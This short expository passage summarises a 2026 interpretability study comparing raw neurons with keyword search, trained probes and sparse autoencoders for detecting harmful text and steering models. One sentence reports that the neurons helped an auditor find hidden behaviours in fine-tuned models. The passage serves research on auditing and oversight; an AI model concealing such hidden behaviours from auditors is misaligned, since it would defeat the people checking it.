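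The best evidence so far on the usefulness of neurons comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons without any further training and compared them with standard tools. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a company that has such examples and only wants to catch harmful requests would still do better with a probe. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. This is a better record against baselines than sparse autoencoders had in 2025, and it does not require training a dictionary.
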